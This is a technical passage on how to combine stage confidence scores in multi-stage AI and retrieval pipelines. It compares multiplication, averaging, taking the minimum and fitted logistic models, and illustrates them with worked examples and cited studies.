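Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show how far the product of step confidences can be from the true chance of success. An agent takes two steps, and a single toss of a fair coin decides the outcome of both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each, and the product is 0.25. With these same confidences, the true chance that both steps succeed is 0.5 if both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

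For two stages with success rates a and b, the correlation ρ between their outcomes supplies the missing information:

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = ab + \rho\,\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

For retrieval and groundedness this is 0.81 + 0.09ρ. In the utility's records both stages succeeded 85.5% of the time, so ρ is 0.5. The highest possible ρ is 1, which would give 0.90, or 0.09 more than if the stages were independent. The lowest is about −0.11, which would give 0.80, only 0.01 less than if they were independent, because each stage fails 10% of the time and both must therefore succeed at least 80% of the time.

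With three stages, the success rates and pairwise correlations don't determine the probability that all three succeed. Suppose two stages each succeed when their own fair coin lands heads, and a third succeeds when the two coins match. Any two of the stages are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero and multiplying the three success rates gives 1/8. But all three succeed whenever both coins land heads, which happens 1/4 of the time. If the third stage instead succeeded when the coins differed, the success rates and correlations would be the same, but all three stages could never succeed together.

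#### A bound on the error

Lin and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the product's error. Let $p_k$ be the overall success rate of stage k, $q_k$ its success rate when all earlier stages have succeeded, and R the chance that all T stages succeed. Then

$$R - \prod_{k=1}^{T} p_k = \sum_{k=2}^{T} \Bigl(\prod_{t<k} q_t\Bigr)(q_k - p_k)\Bigl(\prod_{t>k} p_t\Bigr)$$

The formula replaces the overall rates with the conditional ones, one stage at a time, and adds up the changes. In the utility's records, groundedness contributes 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.90) × 0.8 = 0.036, and simulation contributes 0.9 × 0.95 × (0.85 − 0.80) ≈ 0.043. These add up to 0.079, the difference between 0.648 and 0.727.

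The other factors in each term are at most 1, so dropping them gives a simple bound:

$$\Bigl|R - \prod_{k=1}^{T} p_k\Bigr| \le \sum_{k=2}^{T} |q_k - p_k|$$

For the utility this is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Each conditional rate also has a formula of its own:

$$q_k = p_k + \rho_k\, s_k\, \sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}$$

Here $R_{k-1}$ is the chance that all the stages before k succeed, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between that event and success at stage k. The standard deviation of the outcome at stage k, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, is $s_k = \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$. The square root in the formula for $q_k$ is 0.33 when $R_{k-1}$ is 0.9, but 3 when $R_{k-1}$ is 0.1. Weak dependence can therefore have a large effect on $q_k$ late in a long run.

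Long runs also make the bound less useful. Lin and colleagues calculate that for 20 steps with a 90% success rate, a constant correlation of about 0.13 pushes the bound above 1, so it rules nothing out. The bound can be informative for three or four stages, but the utility would need records of which stages succeeded in each past case.

### Where dependence comes from

Stages are often dependent because they use the same material. For example, a groundedness checker uses the passages the search returned. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that its checker can miss errors that incorrect passages consistently support. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, therefore checks separately that documents were current on the date of the decision.

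Suppose the search returns an out-of-date pump manual for one proposal in ten, the draft copies it, and nothing else goes wrong at these two stages. If the utility treats groundedness as a test of whether the draft is true, retrieval and groundedness both fail on the same 10% of proposals. Multiplying the two confidences counts each of these errors twice and gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, although 90% of the drafts are true.

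So the product is too low on average, but on a night when the manual is wrong, the engineer sees the same score as on any other night. If the simulator takes the pump's capacity from the same manual, that stage may not catch the error either.

Difficult conditions can also cause failures at several stages. On an unusually hot evening, the incident reports may contain nothing relevant, and the hydraulic model may be running outside the range staff have tested. Retrieval and simulation then tend to fail together.

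Success at one stage can also be associated with failure at another, which makes the simple product too high. For example, an assistant that copies the manual's standard schedule will produce well-supported drafts, but that schedule may be a poor fit for an unusual evening. If the assistant departs from the manual to suit the conditions, the draft is less grounded but the pressure improves.

### What measurements show

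In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) tested a real three-stage pipeline that finds names in a text, matches each name to a database entry and classifies it. He used past cases to set a threshold for each stage that would cover the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the stages were independent and each covered exactly 90%, all three would succeed together 72.9% of the time. On news text, the actual figure was 86.5%.

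That difference could arise without dependence, because 90% was a minimum and the easier stages may have exceeded it. But the failures were heavily concentrated in the sentences on which the name-finding stage was least confident. All three stages succeeded on every sentence in the most confident four-fifths, but on only 30% of those in the remaining fifth. When Kotte instead built synthetic stages from the pipeline's outputs, joint success fell to about 53% at six stages, very close to the 0.9⁶ that independence predicts.

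Lin and colleagues measured dependence more directly, because they had a correctness label for every step. In one experiment, a language model released in 2024 answered chains of four unrelated questions, and a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The questions were either school maths problems or trivia, and the model answered each chain either in one shared conversation or in separate ones. Each of the four conditions had 150 chains.

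The other experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a task. A small language model made 512 attempts at 134 games. A built-in planner calculated how many steps remained to the goal, and the researchers counted a step as correct if it did not increase that number.

| Test | Product of separate success rates | How often every step succeeded |
|---|---|---|
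| Four maths problems, separate conversations | 0.392 | 0.380 |
| Four maths problems, shared conversation | 0.372 | 0.420 |
| ALFWorld, first 20 steps | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| ALFWorld, all 50 steps | 0.139 | 0.274 |

The product was about right for maths problems in separate conversations, where the answers had little connection to each other. It was too low in the other three rows, and by 50 steps the true figure was about twice the product. All three gaps were within the theoretical bound, but at 50 steps the bound was 0.757, which is too loose to be much use.

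The maths result is weak evidence of dependence. The correlation between errors in the shared conversations was 0.089, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.159, and the other three conditions showed no clear correlation. Lin and colleagues chose unrelated questions, so they expected values near zero. ALFWorld is closer to a real pipeline because each step acts on the results of earlier ones.

Some of the dependence between steps in ALFWorld comes from certain games being harder than others. The correlation between a step succeeding and all earlier steps having succeeded was 0.079 over all attempts, but 0.035 among repeated attempts at the same game. The within-game correlation rose to 0.395 when a step counted as successful only if it made progress towards the goal.

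If the utility's pipeline behaves like this, multiplying accurate success rates will make its proposals look riskier than they are. Lowering a gate's threshold can correct for this if the product still ranks proposals well, but an engineer who sees 0.49 can't tell that the real chance is 0.62.

### Why calibrated scores are not enough

These products used success rates that the researchers calculated afterwards. A working pipeline has to multiply the scores it has at the time, and errors in those scores can be much larger than the effect of dependence. In the question chains, the model's average confidence in its answers was 0.90 to 0.98, but only 73% to 79% of the answers were right. Multiplying the stated confidences gave averages of 0.65 to 0.91 for whole chains, but the chains succeeded only 29% to 42% of the time.

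Lin and colleagues separate the two sources of error. With $c_t$ for the confidence stated at step t, and R and $p_t$ as before,

$$\prod_t c_t - R = \Bigl(\prod_t c_t - \prod_t p_t\Bigr) - \Bigl(R - \prod_t p_t\Bigr)$$

For maths problems in a shared conversation, the average product of stated confidences was 0.840 and the true rate was 0.420. Overconfidence at individual steps added 0.468 to this gap, and dependence between steps reduced it by 0.048. Positive dependence therefore offset a little of the overconfidence. In ALFWorld, the stated step confidences were too low on average, so the two errors would tend to reinforce each other.

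Recalibrating each step's confidence can leave problems besides the dependence between steps. Calibration matches a step's score to the average outcome among all cases with that score, but the score may still be wrong for the cases that also have a particular score at another step.

For example, suppose half of the utility's nights are ordinary and half are hot. Retrieval and simulation each succeed 90% of the time on ordinary nights and 50% of the time on hot ones, and their successes are independent within each type of night. The retrieval signal depends on the weather, so it is 0.9 on ordinary nights and 0.5 on hot ones. The simulation signal does not depend on the weather, so it is always 0.7, the stage's average success rate. Both signals are perfectly calibrated.

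| Night | Retrieval signal | Simulation signal | Product | True chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Hot | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The product is too low on ordinary nights and too high on hot ones. Scaling every product by the same factor would make one of the two errors worse. Comparing only the overall averages would miss most of the problem, because the product averages 0.49 and the true chance averages 0.53.

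#### A result from robot navigation

No other formula that uses only the separate calibrated outputs can solve the problem in general. Baral (2026) proves this in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* by comparing two systems whose modules report the same uncertainties but whose errors are related in different ways, so that the combined result has a different distribution in each system. A formula that uses only the reported uncertainties must give the same answer for both systems, so it cannot be calibrated for both.

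Baral demonstrates the cost with a simulated robot crossing the path of a moving obstacle. One module estimates the obstacle's position and another estimates its velocity. The robot multiplies the velocity by three seconds and adds the position to predict where the obstacle will be. Both modules are calibrated, with standard deviations of 0.30 metres and 0.20 metres per second. The variance of the prediction error is

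$$\sigma^2 = 0.30^2 + (3 \times 0.20)^2 + 2 \times 3 \times \rho \times 0.30 \times 0.20$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two modules' errors. A robot that assumes independence sets ρ to zero and gets a standard deviation of about 0.67 metres. If ρ is really 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.88 metres, and an interval that should contain the obstacle 95% of the time contains it 86.46% of the time. If ρ is −0.9, the same interval contains it 99.98% of the time.

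When ρ was 0.9, assuming independence led to 39.7 collisions per 10,000 trials, compared with 8.7 when the robot used the correct correlation. When ρ was −0.9, assuming independence made the robot much too cautious. It had 1.7 collisions per 10,000 trials but stopped for an average of 10.89 steps, compared with 6.74 with the correct correlation. The correctly calibrated robot had 164 collisions in that setting because, although its risk estimates were accurate, its rule allowed it to proceed whenever the predicted risk was below 5%.

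Positive correlation made the robot overconfident because position and velocity errors in the same direction add up to a larger error. In a pipeline, however, positive correlation makes the product of stage success rates too low, because stages fail together in the same runs and leave more runs with no failure.

Baral restored calibration in simulations by estimating the correlation from data. With 1,000 samples recording both modules' errors, coverage was 95.25% at a correlation of 0.9, and 250 samples usually brought it within two percentage points of the target. But the simulations covered only two modules with normally distributed errors, and Baral notes that the dependence between modules in a real system may change with the situation and be impractical to estimate in full.

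### Where multiplication works

Multiplication can work well when the assumptions behind it are roughly true. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studies machines that engineers have proved safe under certain assumptions, such as that the machine starts in a suitable position and moves as its model predicts. While the machine runs, a separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that the assumption holds. Multiplying these estimates gives a confidence that the machine will be safe.

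Their theory covers two assumptions, $A_1$ and $A_2$, with monitor outputs $M_1$ and $M_2$. It requires four conditions.

- Each monitor's calibration error is never larger than a known limit, $e_1$ or $e_2$, at any confidence level.
- Among cases with the same combined score, the two assumptions are independent.
- Once a monitor's output is known, the combined score adds no information about that monitor's assumption.
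- Knowing the combined score does not increase the variance of either monitor's output.

Under these conditions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the product, as a probability that both assumptions hold, is at most

$$\max\Bigl[\,4e_1e_2,\;\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\Bigr]$$

For example, if both limits are 0.05 and both outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025, or about 0.14. With perfectly calibrated monitors, the bound would still be 0.04. The corresponding bound for a weighted average is never below 0.5, so it offers almost no assurance.

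A second theorem limits how overconfident the product can be. If the product is x, the chance that both assumptions hold is at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂), provided x is larger than both e₁ and e₂. With perfect monitors, this minimum is x², so a product of 0.9 guarantees a chance of at least 0.81, but a product of 0.5 guarantees only 0.25. Ruchkin and colleagues conclude that low products should not be trusted as conservative estimates.

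They tested the method on two simulated machines. The first was a car too weak to drive straight up a hill. It had to build up speed by first climbing the opposite slope, and it had to reach the top within 110 steps. It could fail because of its starting position and sensor noise, or because the hill was steeper than in the model. The second was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline and sometimes had a stuck fin. The researchers tuned the monitors on half the data and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The table shows how well each score predicted actual safety.

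| Score | Car: ECE | Car: AUROC | Underwater vehicle: ECE | Underwater vehicle: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone (position) | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Second monitor alone (motion model) | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |

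For the car, the product was much better calibrated than either monitor alone or the weighted average. It matched logistic regression, which learns how to weight the two monitors from past records of both monitors and both assumptions in the same runs. The product doesn't need these joint records, so separate teams can develop and calibrate the monitors. For the underwater vehicle, though, the product was hardly better calibrated than the position monitor alone.

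The product's calibration also depends on neutral tuning of the monitors. When Ruchkin and colleagues tuned each monitor to be cautious, the product's ECE rose to 0.223 for the car and 0.310 for the underwater vehicle. The weighted average then did better, at 0.172 and 0.120. Multiplication compounds caution just as it compounds overconfidence, so a team that builds a safety margin into every stage signal may get a combined score that is far too low.

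The scores predicted actual safety less well than they predicted whether both assumptions held. For the car, the product's ECE was 0.087 for the assumptions and 0.129 for actual safety, while logistic regression's rose from 0.049 to 0.129. One reason is that the car still reached the top in time in 18% of cases in which an assumption failed. Ruchkin and colleagues allow for this in a further theorem, which adds to the score's calibration error the chance that a run is safe even though the model or the assumptions do not cover it.

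### Pipelines that retry

Multiplying stage confidences assumes that the result is right only if every stage is right. Many pipelines correct their own errors and can succeed after a stage fails, which is a serious objection to multiplying at all. *Odds Law* states its rule only for stages with "no error masking", and Lin and colleagues note that their results do not apply to agents that retry a failed tool call or change a plan after a wrong step.

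Suppose the utility's assistant writes a correct draft 80% of the time. A checker catches three-quarters of the wrong drafts, never rejects a correct one, and sends each draft it catches back for one more attempt. If the second attempt also succeeds 80% of the time, the final success rate is

$$0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.92$$

Multiplying the 80% for drafting by the checker's 75% gives 0.60, which does not correspond to anything that happens in this pipeline. But 0.92 may be too optimistic. If the first draft failed because the manual was out of date, the second attempt will probably use the same manual. If the second attempt succeeds only 20% of the time, the final figure falls to 0.83.

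Retries can also make a stage signal less trustworthy. Suppose a bad schedule has a 20% chance of passing the simulator by mistake, and the assistant keeps submitting new bad schedules until one passes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An engineer who sees only the last simulation won't know how many schedules failed before it.

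A product can still describe a pipeline with retries if each factor covers all the attempts at a stage. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives a lower bound of this form for a process with a fixed maximum number of attempts at each step:

$$P(\text{all steps end correctly}) \ge \prod_t \bigl(1 - f_t^{\,n_t}\bigr)(1 - a_t)$$

Here, $f_t$ is an upper limit on the chance that one attempt fails, $n_t$ is the maximum number of attempts, and $a_t$ is an upper limit on a further chance of error that retrying does not reduce. If a search fails 30% of the time, the chance that three attempts all fail is 2.7%. But the limits have to hold after every correct sequence of earlier steps. They would not hold for a search that fails because the utility never scanned the manual, since every later attempt would fail too.

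Another solution is to change what counts as success at a stage. Lin and colleagues consider labelling a step successful if the run can still succeed after it, even if the step was a mistake. The chain rule then applies again by construction. But nobody can observe this label while the pipeline is running, and estimating it is as hard as estimating the chance of final success.

How much retries matter depends on how often they lead to a correct result. In ALFWorld, the agent undid the damage from its first error in about 60% of the attempts with an error, as measured by the planner's remaining route returning to its earlier length. But only 10% of the attempts with an error succeeded, because the agent had used up too many of its 50 steps. Treating the first error as fatal would therefore have been nearly right. The utility could check its own pipeline the same way, by counting how many schedules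 were right after a stage had failed.

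## Averaging stage confidences and taking the lowest

Instead of multiplying tonight's signals, a designer could average them, which gives about 0.867, or take the lowest, which gives 0.8. The average is too high because, according to the utility's records, at most 80% of past proposals with these signals could have been right.

If every stage must succeed, the pipeline can't succeed more often than its least reliable stage. An average is higher than the lowest number in it unless all the numbers are equal. So when the signals are accurate success rates, their average is too high whenever the stages differ. It can come close to the pipeline's true success rate by accident if the signals are too low, as with the cautiously tuned monitors that Ruchkin and colleagues tested.

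### What averaging is for

Averaging works well on a different problem, combining several forecasts of the same thing. In 1906, Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the real weight. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that simple averages are hard to beat, even with methods that give more weight to more accurate forecasters. Averaging helps most when some forecasts are too high and others too low, because the errors cancel.

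The utility's three signals measure different things, so a good simulation result cannot offset a missing pump manual the way a high guess at the ox's weight offsets a low one.

An average is also correct when exactly one of several circumstances will occur. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) discuss this case in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, which is about structured arguments that a system is safe or correct. In one example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from a second and 10% from everything else. Engineers are 90%, 95% and 80% confident that they have dealt with each of these. Their overall confidence is the weighted average:

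$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.905$$

The utility could use a weighted average for the weather. If there is a 60% chance of an ordinary evening and a 40% chance of a hot one, and the schedule works with probability 0.9 on an ordinary evening and 0.6 on a hot one, its overall chance of working is 0.78. But retrieval, groundedness and simulation are not alternatives, because every proposal has to get through all three.

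Choosing the right formula for combining confidences requires knowing how the claims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the choice matters by applying several formulas to the same three confidences, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. If all three claims must be true and are independent, the result is 0.612. If each claim applies to a different, equally important part of the risk, the result is the average, 0.85. If each is separate evidence for the same conclusion and the doubts about them are independent, the result is 0.997.

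### Averaging forecasts of the same event

Averaging can harm calibration even when all the forecasts are about one event. Hora proved in 2004 that averaging two different calibrated forecasts, each in the form of a probability distribution, gives an uncalibrated one. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extended this to any number of forecasts and to yes-or-no events. If calibrated forecasts sometimes differ, any weighted average of them with all positive weights is underconfident. For yes-or-no events, the average tends to be too close to the middle.

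There is a short proof for two forecasts of a yes-or-no event. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the forecasts, m their average, and Y the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Write E for the average over all cases. Because $p_1$ is calibrated, $E[p_1 Y] = E[p_1^2]$, and the same is true of $p_2$. It follows that

$$E[m(Y - m)] = \frac{E[p_1^2] + E[p_2^2]}{2} - E[m^2] = \frac{E[(p_1 - p_2)^2]}{4}$$

If m were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is zero only if the two forecasts always agree. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) proves a more general version, in which the amount of underconfidence also depends on how much the forecasts disagree.

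#### An example with four cases

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example in which two forecasters each say either 0.25 or 0.75, and the four possible pairs of forecasts are equally common.

| First forecast | Second forecast | Average | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Both forecasters are calibrated. For example, when the first forecasts 0.25, the true chance is 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half, which averages 0.25. But when both forecast 0.25, the event never happens, and when both forecast 0.75, it always does. Because the forecasters have different information, their agreement supports a more extreme probability than either forecast, yet the average is still 0.25 or 0.75.

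Recalibration makes the score equal the true chance in all four rows of this example. The designer replaces an average of 0.25 with 0, keeps 0.5, and replaces 0.75 with 1. This works because the two rows with an average of 0.5 also have the same true chance. If their true chances differed, no remapping of the average could match both.

People still average forecasts because doing so can improve the Brier score, for which lower is better. Each forecaster alone scores 0.1875, while the average scores 0.156, or 0.125 after recalibration. So the average is less well calibrated than either forecaster but more accurate overall. Krüger proves that, for the Brier score and a wide family of similar measures, the gain from averaging exactly equals the amount of disagreement between the forecasts.

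The loss of calibration can also be small in practice. When Charpentier and Fernandes Machado averaged two models' predictions on German credit records, the average had a squared calibration error of 0.013, compared with 0.012 and 0.014 for the individual models. Real forecasts are rarely calibrated even before averaging, and many are overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that averaging succeeds partly because it moves overconfident forecasts towards the middle, which can improve them.

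#### Averaging within one stage

These results support averaging scores within a stage. If three language models judge whether the documents support tonight's draft, their scores are forecasts of the same event, so averaging them is reasonable. The utility would then recalibrate the average before using it as the groundedness signal.

The benefit of averaging depends on the judges making different mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that forecasts rarely err in opposite directions, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information. Three judges who read the same out-of-date manual could all approve the same false claim.

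A similar problem affects systems that answer a question several times and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) studied cases where every attempt relied on the same faulty retrieval results. He tested a system that searches a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked facts, and one that compares embeddings. With five attempts per question, all the answers agreed in 42% of the graph system's errors and 59% of the embedding system's. Averaging cannot help in those cases because the answers don't differ.

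### How strong stages offset weak ones

An average across stages can also hide a serious failure. If retrieval and groundedness are both 0.95 and simulation is 0.5, the average is 0.8. An engineer who saw only that score might approve a schedule that has at best an even chance of working.

A weighted average can still hide a very low score. PROBE, the Wi-Fi diagnosis pipeline, gives 30% of the weight to the validity of the evidence and 70% to the two kinds of agreement between models. If the models agreed perfectly but the evidence scored zero, the combined score would be 0.70. PROBE escalates only scores below 0.70, so no person would check the diagnosis. This did not happen in the published tests, where no score exceeded 0.625.

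Safety engineers have debated this weakness for years. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 ways of calculating confidence in safety arguments and built examples where nine of them gave implausible results. In six, good evidence for some claims masked missing or contrary evidence.

One of the methods uses weighted averages, with ratings from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with ten hazards. The rating for safety was the average of two others, one for whether the engineers had found every significant hazard and one for whether they had dealt with the hazards they found. The second was itself an average over the ten hazards. Everything had a rating of 2 except one hazard, which the responsible engineer thought was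 probably not under control. That hazard had a rating of −1, so the average for the ten was

$$\frac{9 \times 2 + (-1)}{10} = 1.7$$

The overall rating was then (2 + 1.7) / 2 = 1.85, close to the maximum even though one hazard was probably not under control.

They then relabelled the nine well-controlled hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence stayed the same, but the average for the hazards fell to 0.5 and the overall rating to 1.25. A pipeline can have the same problem in reverse. If a designer adds seven formatting checks that always score 1 to the stage signals of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, the average rises from 0.8 to 0.94.

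Weighting each hazard in proportion to its risk would prevent the second problem. If the merged hazard carried nine-tenths of the weight, the average would remain 1.7. But the one uncontrolled hazard would still have little effect on the overall rating.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the masking problem because they calculate confidence only after experts have judged the whole argument sound. A claim with very low confidence would fail that review, and the engineers would have to fix it before anyone calculated an average. This is a good answer for a safety argument that experts examine line by line. An automated pipeline has no such review unless the designer adds a minimum standard for each stage, and then the protection comes from that standard rather than from the average.

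Graydon and Holloway's examples also do not show how often averages mislead people. They accept that a method could fail in a few cases and still be accurate in most, but argue that its supporters would need to show this empirically.

### What a low score means to a journal editor

Guérard and colleagues score a language model's verdicts on peer reviewers' comments with another weighted average, 0.15R + 0.25M + 0.45E + 0.15S, where R is retrieval strength, M is model support, E is the specificity of the evidence and S is section coverage. Because R has a weight of only 0.15, a verdict could score 0.85 even if R were zero.

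The paper describes M in two ways. One is how strongly the model judges that the passages support the comment, and the other is how confident the model is in its verdict. These are very different when the verdict is "not supported". Guérard and colleagues do not report the average of M, but it follows from the averages they do report. For "not supported" verdicts,

$$M = \frac{0.463 - 0.15 \times 0.615 - 0.45 \times 0.198 - 0.15 \times 0.388}{0.25} \approx 0.89$$

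The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for each verdict.

| Verdict | Number | Score | R | E | S | M (calculated, not published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 13 | 0.837 | 0.724 | 0.925 | 0.528 | 0.93 |
| Partially supported | 32 | 0.685 | 0.740 | 0.691 | 0.542 | 0.73 |
| Not supported | 33 | 0.463 | 0.615 | 0.198 | 0.388 | 0.89 |
| Insufficient evidence | 2 | 0.387 | 0.615 | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0.92 |

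These values fit the second description. M is almost as high for "not supported" verdicts as for "supported" ones, but it would be low for "not supported" verdicts if it measured support for the comment. Negative verdicts get low scores mainly because of E, not M. E accounts for 0.327 of the 0.374 difference in score between the two kinds of verdict.

A low value of E can mean either that the search missed the evidence or that the paper contains none. Suppose a reviewer praises a paper for explaining how it sampled an archive, but none of the retrieved passages mention sampling. If the search missed the relevant section, the verdict of "not supported" is doubtful. If the paper never explains its sampling, the verdict is right, and an editor should expect the search to find no specific passages. According to the editors' notes, the search did sometimes miss necessary evidence.

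A low score does not necessarily mean that the model had low confidence in its verdict. On average, its confidence in negative verdicts was high. Those verdicts may still be wrong, because a model's confidence in its answers is often a poor guide to whether they are correct.

The editors rated 56 of 80 verdicts correct, 13 mostly correct, 3 partly correct and 8 incorrect. These are probably the same 80 verdicts as in the table, because the number of ratings for each paper matches the number of verdicts. If they are, at least 22 of the 33 "not supported" verdicts (67%) were rated correct or mostly correct, since only 11 of all 80 were rated lower. The average score for these 33 verdicts was only 0.463, so an editor who read the score as the chance that a verdict was at least mostly correct would trust them too little.

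Guérard and colleagues do not test whether the score is calibrated, which would require comparing the score with the editor's rating for each verdict. The overall averages show that the answer would depend on whether "mostly correct" verdicts count as right. The average score was 0.611, while 70% of verdicts were correct and 86% were correct or mostly correct. In a sample of 80, the gap between 0.611 and 70% is small enough to be chance, but the gap between 0.611 and 86% is not.

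The three papers' average scores also don't follow accuracy closely. The paper with the lowest average, 0.569, had 71.9% correct verdicts, while another with an average of 0.630 had only 62.5%. Three papers are too few to draw a conclusion about ranking. But editors who started with the lowest scores would mostly be checking negative verdicts, whether or not those were the doubtful ones.

### Taking the lowest signal

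Taking the lowest signal prevents strong stages from offsetting a weak one. Adding stages that always score 1 also leaves the result unchanged.

If every stage must succeed, though, the whole run can't be right more often than its least reliable stage. It is right that often only if the other stages never fail on a run where that stage succeeds. The utility's runs were right 72.7% of the time, so an engineer who read 0.8 as an estimate of that rate would be too confident.

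This upper limit can fail even when the signals are calibrated. On ordinary nights in the earlier weather example, the lowest signal was 0.7, but the true chance that both stages succeeded was 0.81. The limit is guaranteed only if each signal equals the stage's success rate among cases with the same full set of signals, as in the utility's 1,000 records.

#### Ranking proposals by their weakest stage

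The lowest signal could still be useful for ranking proposals, even if it is too high as a probability estimate. Whether it ranks them correctly depends on how failures overlap, for example when one proposal has a single weak stage and another has three mediocre ones.

| Proposal | Stage signals | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

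The lowest signal does not always rank proposals better than the average does. If the stages fail independently, the product of their signals is correct, and proposal A is slightly more likely to be right than proposal B. The lowest signal is correct when failures overlap as much as possible, in which case B is much more likely to be right.

Taking the lowest signal is also sensitive to random error. Suppose three stages each have a true success rate of 0.9, but each signal is independently equally likely to be 0.8 or 1. The lowest signal is 0.8 unless all three are 1, which happens one time in eight, so it averages 0.825. With more stages, the average would be lower. A reviewer would often see a warning about a stage that was no weaker than the others.

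#### A separate threshold for each stage

A more basic problem is that raw signals can be on different scales. A rank-fusion score, for example, is so small that it would almost always be the lowest signal, however good the search was. A designer can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each stage and sending a proposal to a person if any signal falls below its threshold.

Julka tested a similar rule on the system that searches a knowledge graph, accepting an answer only if separate checks of the answer, the evidence and the retrieval all indicated low risk. Of the accepted answers, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. This result supports requiring every check to pass, at least for deciding which answers need review.

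False alarms add up under such a rule. If each of three checks wrongly flags 10% of good proposals, and these mistakes are independent, then 27% of good proposals go to the engineer. Loosening the thresholds reduces this number but lets more bad proposals through.

#### Using retrieval as a ceiling

A designer can also apply the rule to one stage by capping the combined score at the retrieval signal:

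$$\text{Score} = \min(\text{retrieval signal},\ \text{score from the other stages})$$

The lowest stage confidence caps the score because an answer based on poor documents should not score high just for matching them closely. If retrieval confidence is 0.3 and the other stages are at 0.95, the engineer sees 0.3.

The ceiling works only if the retrieval signal falls when the search fails. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) describes searches where the signal doesn't fall, because finding the right document requires reasoning, not just matching similar words or topics. In these searches, a document can score highly and still be irrelevant to the task. For example, the assistant might retrieve a manual for the wrong pump with a similarity of 0.9, and a ceiling of 0.9 would give the engineer almost no protection.

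*The Magnitude Mirage* recommends looking at the gap between scores instead of their size. In a successful search, one document tends to score well above the rest, while in a failed search the scores are close together. The gap is not a safe ceiling on its own either, because Veselý found that a successful search can also return several equally good documents.

A ceiling can also be too strict. Language models can answer some questions without documents, so the assistant may propose a schedule that works well even though the search found nothing useful. The engineer would then see a low score for it. That may be acceptable if the utility requires documents to support every change, but the score would then measure compliance with that policy, not the chance that the schedule is right.

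## Fitting the combined score to final outcomes

The product, the average and the lowest signal are fixed formulas, which designers choose without looking at how the stages behave together. A designer with records of past cases can instead fit a statistical model that takes the stage signals as inputs and estimates the probability that the final outcome is right. This is the best solution to the problems with fixed formulas, because the signals only have to carry some information about the outcome and don't have to be probabilities, share a scale or be independent.

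Of the 1,000 past proposals with the same three signals as tonight's, 727 were right, so the utility can score tonight's proposal at 0.727 with little need for a model. Few pipelines have that many past cases with the same combination of signals. For the rest, a model helps because it also uses similar cases.

### Learning the weights

The usual model is logistic regression. When its inputs are the outputs of other models, the method is called logistic stacking. With R, G and S for the retrieval, groundedness and simulation signals, and p for the probability that the proposal is right,

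$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1R + b_2G + b_3S$$

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 for an even chance and positive for anything better. Fitting means finding the four numbers on the right that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Suppose the utility's fitted numbers are −8.4, 4, 2 and 5. Tonight's signals then give log-odds of −8.4 + 3.6 + 1.8 + 4.0 = 1.0, which is a probability of about 0.73. A simulation signal of 0.9 would raise the probability to 0.82.

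The weights can account for dependence between stages. In the earlier weather example, the product was too low on ordinary nights and too high on hot ones. The simulation signal was the same every night, so a model can't learn anything from it. But an intercept of −4.3 and a weight of 6.4 on the retrieval signal give the true chances, 0.81 on ordinary nights and 0.25 on hot ones. The large weight reflects that a weak retrieval signal also predicts problems in the simulation stage, so it doesn't measure how much retrieval itself matters.

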